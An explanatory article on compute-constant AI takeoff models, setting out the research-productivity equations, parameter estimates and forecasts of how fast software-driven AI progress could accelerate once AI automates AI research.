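# Compute-constant takeoff models and the treatment of software progress as parallel copies

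## What is a compute-constant takeoff model?

A compute-constant takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems do the research that improves them, assuming the stock of computer chips stays the same. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people, and "compute" to mean computing hardware and the calculations it performs. The models use an equation from economic growth theory, with AI systems in place of human researchers.

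Compute-constant takeoff models are attempts to make the idea of an intelligence explosion precise. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less.

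Machines that can design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may have to wait for something that AI cannot supply. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the first obstacle with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The hardware in their example has room for a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers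 then running need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If the number of papers needed for each doubling instead rises more slowly, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds eight months. Taken literally, this means infinite progress by the eighth month, but Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to intervene at some point. On the dividing line between the two cases, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, so every doubling takes two months and growth is steady.

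### Why hold hardware fixed?

AI developers can make better systems in two ways: by using more computation, which means buying more chips or waiting for better ones, or by improving the software. In this literature, software means everything other than hardware, including the design of the neural network, the training procedure, the data, the later fine-tuning, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Eth and Davidson give GPT-3 as an example of improvement that came almost entirely from more computation. It was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and hold a coherent conversation.

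One reason to study software alone is that a laboratory can use an improved AI system in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires what Chan and colleagues call "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". In the January 2023 post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson argued that the production of AI chips is hard to scale up, even for buyers with plenty of money, because the supply chain is so complex.

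This is a better argument for a takeoff of a few months than for one of a year or two, because chips already on order keep arriving. Nobody who builds these models expects the amount of hardware to stay constant, and at present it is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI (2026) puts that company's annualized spending at close to $40 billion.

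Compute-constant models hold compute fixed mainly to isolate the feedback loop in software research. If software research could sustain an acceleration with no new chips, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion, and any new chips would only add to the pace. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden therefore call the assumption conservative in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Whether software progress can sustain itself also matters for policy. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on rules that apply above some amount of training computation, and Eth and Davidson warn that fast software progress would soon make such thresholds out of date.

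### The research equation

The equation at the centre of the models comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and its original subject was the growth of whole economies. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, an economy's growth rate was proportional to the amount of research it did. That did not fit the record. The number of researchers had risen enormously in the twentieth century, and growth had not sped up. Jones's remedy was to let further advances become harder as technology advances, so that a growing research workforce is needed just to keep growth going. In the notation usual in the AI literature, the equation is

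dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which for Jones was the productivity of an economy and in a takeoff model is the quality of AI software, usually written *S*. *dA/dt* is the rate at which that level rises. *L* is research labour, the number of researchers at work. δ (delta) is a scaling constant that fits the equation to the units and to the pace of progress observed at the start.

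λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists generally expect less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and because some work is hard to divide, an effect they call "stepping on toes". Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6. Doubling the researchers then multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and ten times as many researchers multiply it by about 4. Going from ten times to a hundred times as many brings another factor of 4, for a total of 16. Each tenfold increase helps as much, proportionally, as the one before, and this continues for as long as one cares to add researchers.

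β (beta) governs how much harder ideas become to find. Take Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 0.25 and keep the number of researchers constant. Once technology has doubled, the same people add about 1.7 times as much to it each month as they did before, since they have better technology to work with. But the next doubling requires twice as large an addition, so it takes about 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second takes a little over 14 and the third 17. The eleventh would take more than five and a half years. With a β of zero every doubling would take 12 months, and with a β of 1 each would take twice as long as the last.

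A takeoff depends mostly on which of the two exponents is larger. In these models, doubling software also doubles the AI research workforce, while the number of human researchers stays the same. The larger workforce multiplies the rate of growth by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β, so progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) expresses this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, r is 2.4. Davidson and Houlden halve this to 1.2, because they attribute only half of software progress to research labour and the rest to the hardware on which researchers run experiments.

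Economists have applied the equation well beyond its first use, to computer chips, agriculture and medicine, but the results are not entirely encouraging. Researchers have to decide what counts as research input, and Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of input explains the data significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference. Nobody believes that λ is zero, but the finding shows that the historical data are little help in determining whether it is 0.4 or 0.8.

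Growth models that the economist Phil Trammell calls "second-wave" offer a rival explanation of the facts that troubled Jones. In these models, a larger population develops a wider range of products, so the research effort devoted to each product stays the same and growth does not speed up. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell observes that forecasters of advanced AI have almost always used Jones's approach instead. He worries that they have anchored on it too heavily, though he thinks it accounts for most of the slowdown in progress per unit of research.

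### Effective compute, and two kinds of efficiency

Forecasters use a common unit, effective compute, to compare software progress with hardware progress. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines it as physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. For example, one arithmetic operation spent on training an AI with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. By this measure, a laboratory that doubles its chips makes the same gain as one that finds a way to train equally good models with half the computation.

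Davidson and Houlden assume that the effective compute used in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they attribute half of overall AI progress to software. If hardware is fixed, researchers would therefore have to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of recent AI progress.

Better software can save computation both in training a model and in running it. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for models that predict text as well as GPT-2 did, which means the computation needed halved about every nine months. Runtime efficiency is how much work a trained model can do on a given set of chips.

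Training and runtime efficiency have tended to improve at similar rates. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI figures for image recognition, in which the computation needed to run a system of fixed quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the computation needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both halved every 15 or 16 months. For language models, they found a halving time of about 8 months for training and 3.6 months for the price of running a model. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so they settled on a halving time of six months for both kinds of efficiency. A later estimate, quoted in the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is based on price data with the effect of cheaper hardware removed. It puts the improvement at threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

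The difference between runtime and training efficiency matters a good deal for a takeoff model. If runtime efficiency doubles, chips that ran 100,000 copies of an AI researcher can now run 200,000. (Numbers of this size are realistic. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, because training takes so much more computation than running.) If training efficiency doubles, the developer can train the same model with half the computation or a better model with the same computation. Developers usually prefer the better model, which is not equivalent to two copies of the old one, so anyone who wants a single number for "software" has to decide how many copies it is worth.

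### How the models developed

Davidson's 2023 model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, let hardware change as well as software. It grew out of Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting report in which algorithms and chips improved at steady rates whatever happened in AI research. Davidson replaced the steady rates with research equations of Jones's type and let AI take over a growing share of the research. Software quality, the computation that a dollar buys, and spending on the largest training run could all rise. Davidson used the model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute, and in the median simulation the transition took about three years.

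The later models begin where that one ends. Davidson had also guessed that going from AI at the level of human professionals to AI far beyond them would take less than a year, chiefly because so much AI labour would become available for software research. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson examined that step separately. They assumed that AI could do every task in AI research and that hardware did not grow, then asked whether r was above 1. They concluded that it probably was, based on rather patchy evidence from image recognition and other fields of software.

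In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden moved from asking whether AI progress would accelerate to estimating by how much. Their simulation adds an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and a limit on how good software can become. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to put much faith in the exact figures. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also begin with fixed compute, but then let the income from better AI pay for more chips.

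By Davidson and Houlden's definition, software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI in parallel, or when some other improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would. The equation therefore treats every software advance as additional researchers, with no limit on their number. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell criticized Jones's model for having no hard limit on how much research can go on in parallel at a given time. With a λ of 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 4,000 times faster, so a ten-year research programme would take less than a day. But some experiments cannot begin until others have finished, however many researchers there are. If these models count better software as more researchers working in parallel, how do their forecasts change when some of the research has to be done in sequence?

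## How does the model turn better software into faster research?

In Davidson and Houlden's model, better software speeds up research by adding to the supply of research labour. The model has three equations, beginning with a version of Jones's:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

The software level, *S*, and the exponents λ and β play the same parts as before. What is new is *R*, research input, which has two ingredients. *L* is the labour that AI systems supply, and *C* is experiment compute, the hardware on which they test their ideas. The letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for constants that fit the equations to the pace of progress at the start. (The *d* in L = dS is one of these constants and has nothing to do with the d's in dS/dt.)

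α (alpha) sets how much labour counts for in research, relative to experiments. Davidson and Houlden's middle value is 0.5, so if labour doubles while experiment compute stays the same, research input rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. With a λ of 0.6, the pace of progress then rises by a factor of only 1.23. Ten times as much labour doubles the pace, and a hundred times as much quadruples it. If labour were the only input, ten times as much would quadruple the pace by itself.

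Fixed experiment compute therefore weakens the effect of extra labour considerably, but it never stops progress. The formula for *R* has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for missing hardware. With an elasticity below 1, a fixed set of chips would cap *R* however much labour was added. Davidson and Houlden call the elasticity of 1 an important assumption.

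The feedback enters through the equation L = dS, in which labour (L) doubles whenever software (S) does. This is nearly true by definition, because Davidson and Houlden measure software by the number of parallel copies that would be equally useful. Human researchers do not appear in the equation because by this stage AI has taken over their work.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the same substitution, writing AI labour as computation multiplied by software efficiency. He traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who used it to describe AI speeding up the improvement of computer chips. Ord notes that if *S* measures efficiency, nothing in the model becomes more intelligent. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also put research effort into making the AI smarter.

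### When does progress accelerate?

To see what the feedback does, put dS in place of *L* in the formula for research input. Experiment compute is constant, so it can join the other constants in a single number, *K*:

dS/dt = K S^(λα + 1 − β)

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = K S^(λα − β)

As in Jones's equation, a higher λ speeds up software growth and a higher β slows it, but α now weakens the contribution of labour. When software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last.

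Davidson and Houlden define p = λα and r = λα/β. They prefer these to the original exponents because the historical evidence bears most directly on *r*, which one can estimate by comparing growth in software with growth in research effort. Since β equals p/r, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The exponent is zero when *r* is 1, so this is the threshold for acceleration.

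So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but *p* also affects how sharply. Chan and colleagues use a similar equation without experiment compute. Their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). This gives an *r* of about 1.4, not far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Yet each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last, compared with 97% in Davidson and Houlden's model. With an initial doubling time of four and a half months, the pace of progress in Chan and colleagues' model rises tenfold in about 17 months.

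Most of that acceleration comes from the high λ. With the same *r* and a *p* of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last. A λ of 1.4 is also hard to believe, because it means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. This is the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect, and the usual form of Jones's equation does not allow it. The 17-month figure therefore deserves less weight than the finding that *r* may be above 1.

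(Readers who compare these papers should know that Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent on software in the combined equation. The threshold is 1 there too, but the scale is different. Davidson and Houlden's middle values give an *r* of 1.2 on their own definition and 1.05 on Ord's.)

### How fast is the first doubling?

If λ is 0.6, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2. These values determine how long each doubling takes relative to the last, but not how long the first one takes.

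Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. This is faster than the six months they assume training efficiency takes to double, because they think the better models from efficient training are worth more than extra copies. They then assume that software progress jumps to a higher speed when AI takes over the research. The size of the jump depends on their definition of taking over, which is replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast.

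The evidence for the size of the jump is mostly expert guesswork. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that such systems would speed up AI progress as a whole by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, that corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers considered the sources of the speed-up one at a time, their answers implied a factor of 28. The results of a different survey, about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, imply a factor of 21. The model's equations give about 15.

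Davidson and Houlden choose a middle value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They set it below most of the estimates because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements by the time full automation arrives.

A speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. This acceleration is very gentle, since software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles. Even so, if *r* stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 11 months, and software would then be infinitely good.

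### The ceiling on software

Davidson and Houlden avoid the infinity by capping how good software can get. No program will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert, so there must be a limit. They place this limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

The estimate starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and the estimate assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28 operations. Matching human efficiency would then be a gain of 4 orders of magnitude, or between 2 and 6 allowing for uncertainty. The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude would come from learning more efficiently than people do.

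One reason to expect gains beyond the human level is that the brain gets very little data for its size. Language models learn most efficiently when trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per adjustable parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. If the rule for language models held for brains, a system with a better balance of size and data could match human learning with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow quite different rules, and they say this part of their estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

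Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the model counts each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress. This puts the ceiling 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace. Software has doubled four times a year while contributing half of all progress, so a year of overall AI progress equals eight software doublings. The midpoint, 11 years, is therefore 88 doublings.

Progress starts to slow before software reaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from *r* each time software doubles, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after losing a sixth of its value, so progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after about 15 doublings. The fastest doubling takes between eight and nine days, so the peak pace is only a third higher than the starting pace. By the thirtieth doubling, the pace is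 back to where it started, and it keeps falling.

### What drives the result?

Over the first year, the median run produces about 35 software doublings, or 4.4 years of AI progress at the recent rate. The table below shows how that figure changes when one assumption varies and the others stay at their middle values. The numbers come from applying Davidson and Houlden's rule one doubling at a time.

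| Change to the median run | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 4.4 |
| No initial speed-up | 4 | 0.5 |
| AI workforce never grows after the initial speed-up | 11 | 1.4 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 53 | 6.7 |
| *r* starts at 0.4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| *r* starts at 3.6 | 88 (the ceiling) | 11 |

At the middle values, the initial jump matters more than the feedback. The feedback loop alone produces four doublings in a year, hardly more than before, while the jump alone produces 11. Adding the feedback to the jump roughly triples the year's progress, mainly by preventing a slowdown. If the pace had stayed at eight times its old level all year, software would have doubled 32 times, almost as often as it does in the full model.

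This is quite different from the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which progress starts modestly and becomes extremely fast. These equations produce that picture only with a higher *r*. If *r* starts at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, ten years of progress take about twelve weeks, and the doublings at the end of that period take minutes rather than days.

The gradual fall in *r* matters just as much, and there is little evidence for it. If *r* stayed at 1.2 until software reached the ceiling, the median run would cover all 11 years of progress in ten and a half months, instead of 4.4 years of progress in twelve months. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or they might collapse much earlier because further improvements need huge experiments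 that fixed hardware cannot run.

### The simulated forecasts

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with values drawn at random from each input's range. The draws are log-uniform, so intervals spanning the same ratio are equally likely. For example, *r* is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. This choice of distribution and range alone implies a 58% chance that *r* starts above 1.

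| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 12% |

The authors' headline chances of 60% and 20% are the one-year figures, rounded. They consider only a rougher conclusion meaningful, which is that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and could be more than ten times as fast. At three times the current pace, one year would bring three years of progress, and three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. The authors do not expect progress to be thirty times as fast unless AI research finds a radically new approach, since on their assumptions that would require 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement.

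Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models changes the one-year forecasts by only a percentage point or two. If AI takes over research gradually, over five years, instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this rise to the inputs. The gradual simulation starts earlier, when easier improvements are still to be made, so they give it a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling.

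Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar probability from different assumptions. Davidson and Houlden start from fully automated research, whereas Tadepalli has AI gradually take over research tasks while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. It requires two kinds of returns to both exceed 1. The return on efficiency is more likely to fall short, and he estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

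The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a central estimate slightly above 1 with a wide range on either side always gives a probability close to one half. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but Chan and colleagues report that two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs combined, but existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

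Davidson and Houlden list some limitations that would remain even if every input were known exactly. They assume that progress follows smooth trends, that more effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in the past, and that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe. They also leave out how AI systems would improve the software, such as by designing new algorithms or generating better training data.

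The model treats all of these improvements as additional labour. By the end of the first year in the median run, the AI workforce, given by L = dS, is more than 30 billion times larger than at the start. Nobody expects to run that many copies on the same chips, and much of the increase represents AI systems that are smarter or think faster. Davidson and Houlden convert these gains into an equivalent number of copies using assumptions they call speculative.

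## Why is a software improvement counted as extra copies?

Better software can make AI researchers faster, smarter or able to run on less compute. Davidson and Houlden combine these gains into a single software level by converting each one into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. For example, suppose an improvement makes 100,000 AI researchers better at their work. If adding another 100,000 of the old researchers would have sped up research by the same amount, the software level has doubled.

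A doubling in this unit is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because extra copies have diminishing returns. With *p* at 0.3, twice as many copies raise the pace of research by 23%, so anything else that raises the pace by 23% also counts as a doubling. An improvement that doubled the pace would count as a tenfold increase in software, and one that made research ten times as fast would count as a 2,000-fold one. The 30-billion-fold growth of the AI workforce in the median run is less absurd than it looks, because it amounts to a 1,400-fold increase in pace, before subtracting the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

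Counting software improvements as extra copies has two practical advantages. First, gains in runtime efficiency need no conversion, since halving the compute needed to run an AI system allows twice as many copies on the same hardware. Second, economists estimate *r* from historical headcounts, and nobody has a comparable record of what happened to a field as its researchers became more intelligent. If AI labour is also measured as a number of workers, an *r* estimated from people can apply to AI systems.

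### How the estimate of *r* gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with a figure from human research and adjust it five times. Each adjustment is in effect a multiplication, so readers can see how much it contributes.

| Step | Multiplies *r* by | *r* afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 | Statistical estimate from historical data |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
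| Improvements made after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 | Guess |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | Guess |
| Hardware stays at one scale | 0.56 | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured rates |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 0.7 | 1.2 | Extrapolation from an assumed ceiling |

The starting figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision. Each time cumulative research effort doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times, rising about 2.6-fold. This is the best-supported number in the table, but Eth and Davidson give it a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4 and warn that headcount may be a poor measure of research effort, for example because the average quality of researchers may have changed. They also list Epoch AI's central estimates for four less relevant fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training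 by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Deciding whose effort to count is also hard. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models from the number of published papers on language processing, but noted that this count misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", a technique heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the staff and hardware of AI companies also misses ideas, because it leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have grown more slowly than company inputs, so including them would probably raise *r*.

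A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train a model with twice the effective compute, and Davidson and Houlden next estimate how many doublings of copies that model is worth. Half a doubling comes from the better algorithm also reducing the compute needed to run the model by a factor of about 1.4. The rest comes from the model being better at research. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They choose 2, giving more weight to the experiments.

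This factor of 2 doubles *r*, and the forecast's three-month doubling time for software also depends on it. With the 1.7 from the experiments alone, *r* would have ended at 1.02, almost exactly on the threshold for acceleration, and with the 2.5 from human productivity it would have ended at 1.5.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts and programs that let a model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as an increase of about a hundredfold. This is evidence that the gains are large, but it doesn't measure how much research effort they took, which is needed to estimate *r*. The figure of 1.45 is a compromise between the possibility of large gains,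 particularly in thinking speed, and the worry that such techniques soon run out unless the underlying model improves too.

The remaining steps all lower *r*, since the historical estimates come from a period when hardware was growing quickly. More hardware let researchers run more experiments, and some of the progress credited to extra people was due to those experiments. Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* by only a quarter to account for this. They argue that the most valuable experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that laboratories can run no more of those than before because the largest runs have grown too.

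Reducing *r* by a quarter is mild by the standards of their own model, which gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in research input. If useful experiment compute had historically grown as fast as the number of researchers, removing that growth would halve *r*, giving a final figure of 0.8 instead of 1.2. A reduction of a quarter assumes that useful experiment compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill give hardware about two-thirds of the weight and divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. The same division at this point in the table would leave a final *r* of about 0.5.

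When the scale of hardware is fixed, researchers also miss the easy discoveries that may become available each time computers get larger. Davidson and Houlden adjust for this by multiplying *r* by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in image recognition. OpenAI tracked the computation needed for a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, while Epoch AI used a broader method and found 9 months. Both rates are measured, but attributing the gap between them to hardware scale is a judgement, as is applying the same ratio to modern AI.

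The last reduction allows for the progress people will make before AI takes over research. Returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, so software may come to resemble other fields as it matures. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its ceiling and that *r* falls linearly to zero as software approaches it. They expect 3 orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which reduces *r* by 30%. If AI took over three years earlier, with software improving at the same rate until then, the reduction would be half as large, leaving *r* at about 1.4.

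Taken together, the upward adjustments multiply *r* by 2.9 and the downward ones by 0.3, so the final figure is close to the original 1.4. That is a coincidence of several rough judgements, and lowering any one factor by a sixth would bring *r* down to 1. The authors allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson had earlier settled on 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, without the step-by-step calculation. (The model's β of 0.25 is not independent evidence, since it follows from an *r* of 1.2 and a *p* of 0.3.)

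### What if one counts only literal copies?

Because converting ability into copies is speculative, Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* from runtime efficiency alone. They start from the same 1.4, but that figure is for training efficiency, and a gain in training efficiency does not always produce an equal gain in runtime efficiency.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as training compute increases. Suppose a new algorithm gets the same performance from a model half the size. The smaller model takes half as much compute to run. It also needs half as much training data, and each piece of data takes half as much compute to process, so training takes a quarter as much compute as before. The fourfold gain in training efficiency comes with only a twofold gain in runtime efficiency.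 Other improvements reduce the compute for training and running by the same factor. A fourfold gain in training efficiency therefore brings a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency, and *r* for runtime efficiency lies between 0.7 and 1.4. Davidson and Houlden take it to be about 1.

They then raise the estimate to between 1 and 2, because developers can reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, send easy tasks to smaller models, remove unneeded parameters, store numbers less precisely, or save intermediate results for reuse. The authors conclude that *r* is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

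That range cannot be compared directly with the main estimate of 1.2, because the main estimate includes three reductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns, and the efficiency-only estimate includes none. Before those reductions the main estimate was 4, so leaving out capability gains lowers it by a factor of two to four. If the same reductions apply to runtime efficiency, the range of 1 to 2 becomes 0.3 to 0.6. On these numbers, running more copies on the same compute would not sustain an acceleration by itself, and the case for an acceleration depends on how much is gained by making AI researchers smarter.

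### Can enough ordinary researchers equal one brilliant one?

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper doubted that ability could be converted into copies at all. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI systems might make advances in a month that no number of human-level researchers working in parallel could make in the same time. The historical data cover fields that gained more people of ordinary human ability, and include almost nothing about researchers far beyond that range.

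The reader argued in part that a person who could absorb the entire internet would approach a field from a new direction, and might easily make many discoveries that were nearly impossible for everyone else. The past rate at which ideas became harder to find would then be a poor guide to that person's first year of work. This could happen again each time a new AI system became the most intelligent researcher in the world.

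Ho and Whitfill make a related point with GPT-2. An infinite number of copies of it would arguably have little effect on the world. (Davidson and Houlden's copies can already do every part of AI research, so they do not have this problem at the start, but a larger number of weaker workers may still fail to replace a better one.)

Davidson agreed with much of the objection. He expects most of the progress in a software intelligence explosion to come from smarter AI rather than extra copies, partly because copies will already be plentiful and adding more may help less than it does today. He defends the model on the grounds that it compares small differences in ability, for which a comparison makes sense, and then adds them up, so it never has to compare a genius directly with a crowd.

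Davidson illustrated this with made-up numbers. He supposed that a researcher one standard deviation above average in productivity is as useful as three average researchers, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumed that each further standard deviation also makes progress 1.5 times as fast. A "super-genius" between five and six standard deviations above average would then speed up progress tenfold. In the model, this person counts as about 500 average researchers, although in reality perhaps no number of average researchers could achieve that speed-up. Davidson argued that this does not matter if the first standard deviation does make progress 1.5 times as fast and each later one has the same effect.

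Davidson wrote that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions that should "(hopefully!) roughly cancel out". It converts quality gains into an equivalent number of copies, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. The second assumption would be extremely unrealistic for literal copies, but it becomes reasonable if most of the "copies" represent greater ability and greater ability keeps helping without limit.

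### When do the errors cancel?

If every improvement made AI smarter and every step in ability were worth the same, the errors would cancel exactly. The model would convert a 1.5-fold speed-up into three copies and then back into a 1.5-fold speed-up. Copies would be only a unit of account, so it would not matter whether a laboratory could use 500 researchers at once.

The cancellation fails if some of the growth consists of literal copies. When a laboratory reduces the compute needed to run an existing model and uses the savings to run more copies, no gain in quality justifies assuming unlimited returns, so the forecast is too fast once additional copies stop helping. How much this matters depends on how developers use their gains. Davidson and Houlden quote a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many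 copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. At two doublings of software for each doubling of training efficiency, this would appear in the takeoff model as a trillionfold increase in copies. Only 3 of those 12 orders of magnitude would be literal copies, so if Greenblatt is right, most of the growth is of the kind Davidson's defence requires.

The assumption of equal steps is harder to defend. Six steps worth a factor of 1.5 each speed up research about 11-fold. If the value of a step rose gradually from 1.5 to 2, the speed-up would be 28-fold, and the model would predict too slow a takeoff. If the value fell gradually from 1.5 to 1, the speed-up would be less than fourfold. Steps might become more valuable because, as the LessWrong reader said, a new kind of mind finds new things easy. They might become less valuable if even a brilliant researcher has to wait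 for experiments. A small error in estimating the first step's value also compounds, since six steps at 1.3 give less than half the speed-up of six at 1.5.

In the same discussion, Davidson checked the size of the steps against a combination of two other estimates. His middle values imply that ten times as much effective compute makes researchers' progress about 4 times as fast, because it counts as a hundredfold increase in copies and 100^0.3 is about 4. The first of the other estimates came from a survey of researchers for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, about how much more productive a laboratory would be if top experts replaced its median researchers. The second was Greenblatt's guess at how much effective compute it takes to improve an AI system from the level of a weaker human expert to that of a stronger one. Together they implied that ten times as much effective compute makes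 progress only 2.2 times as fast.

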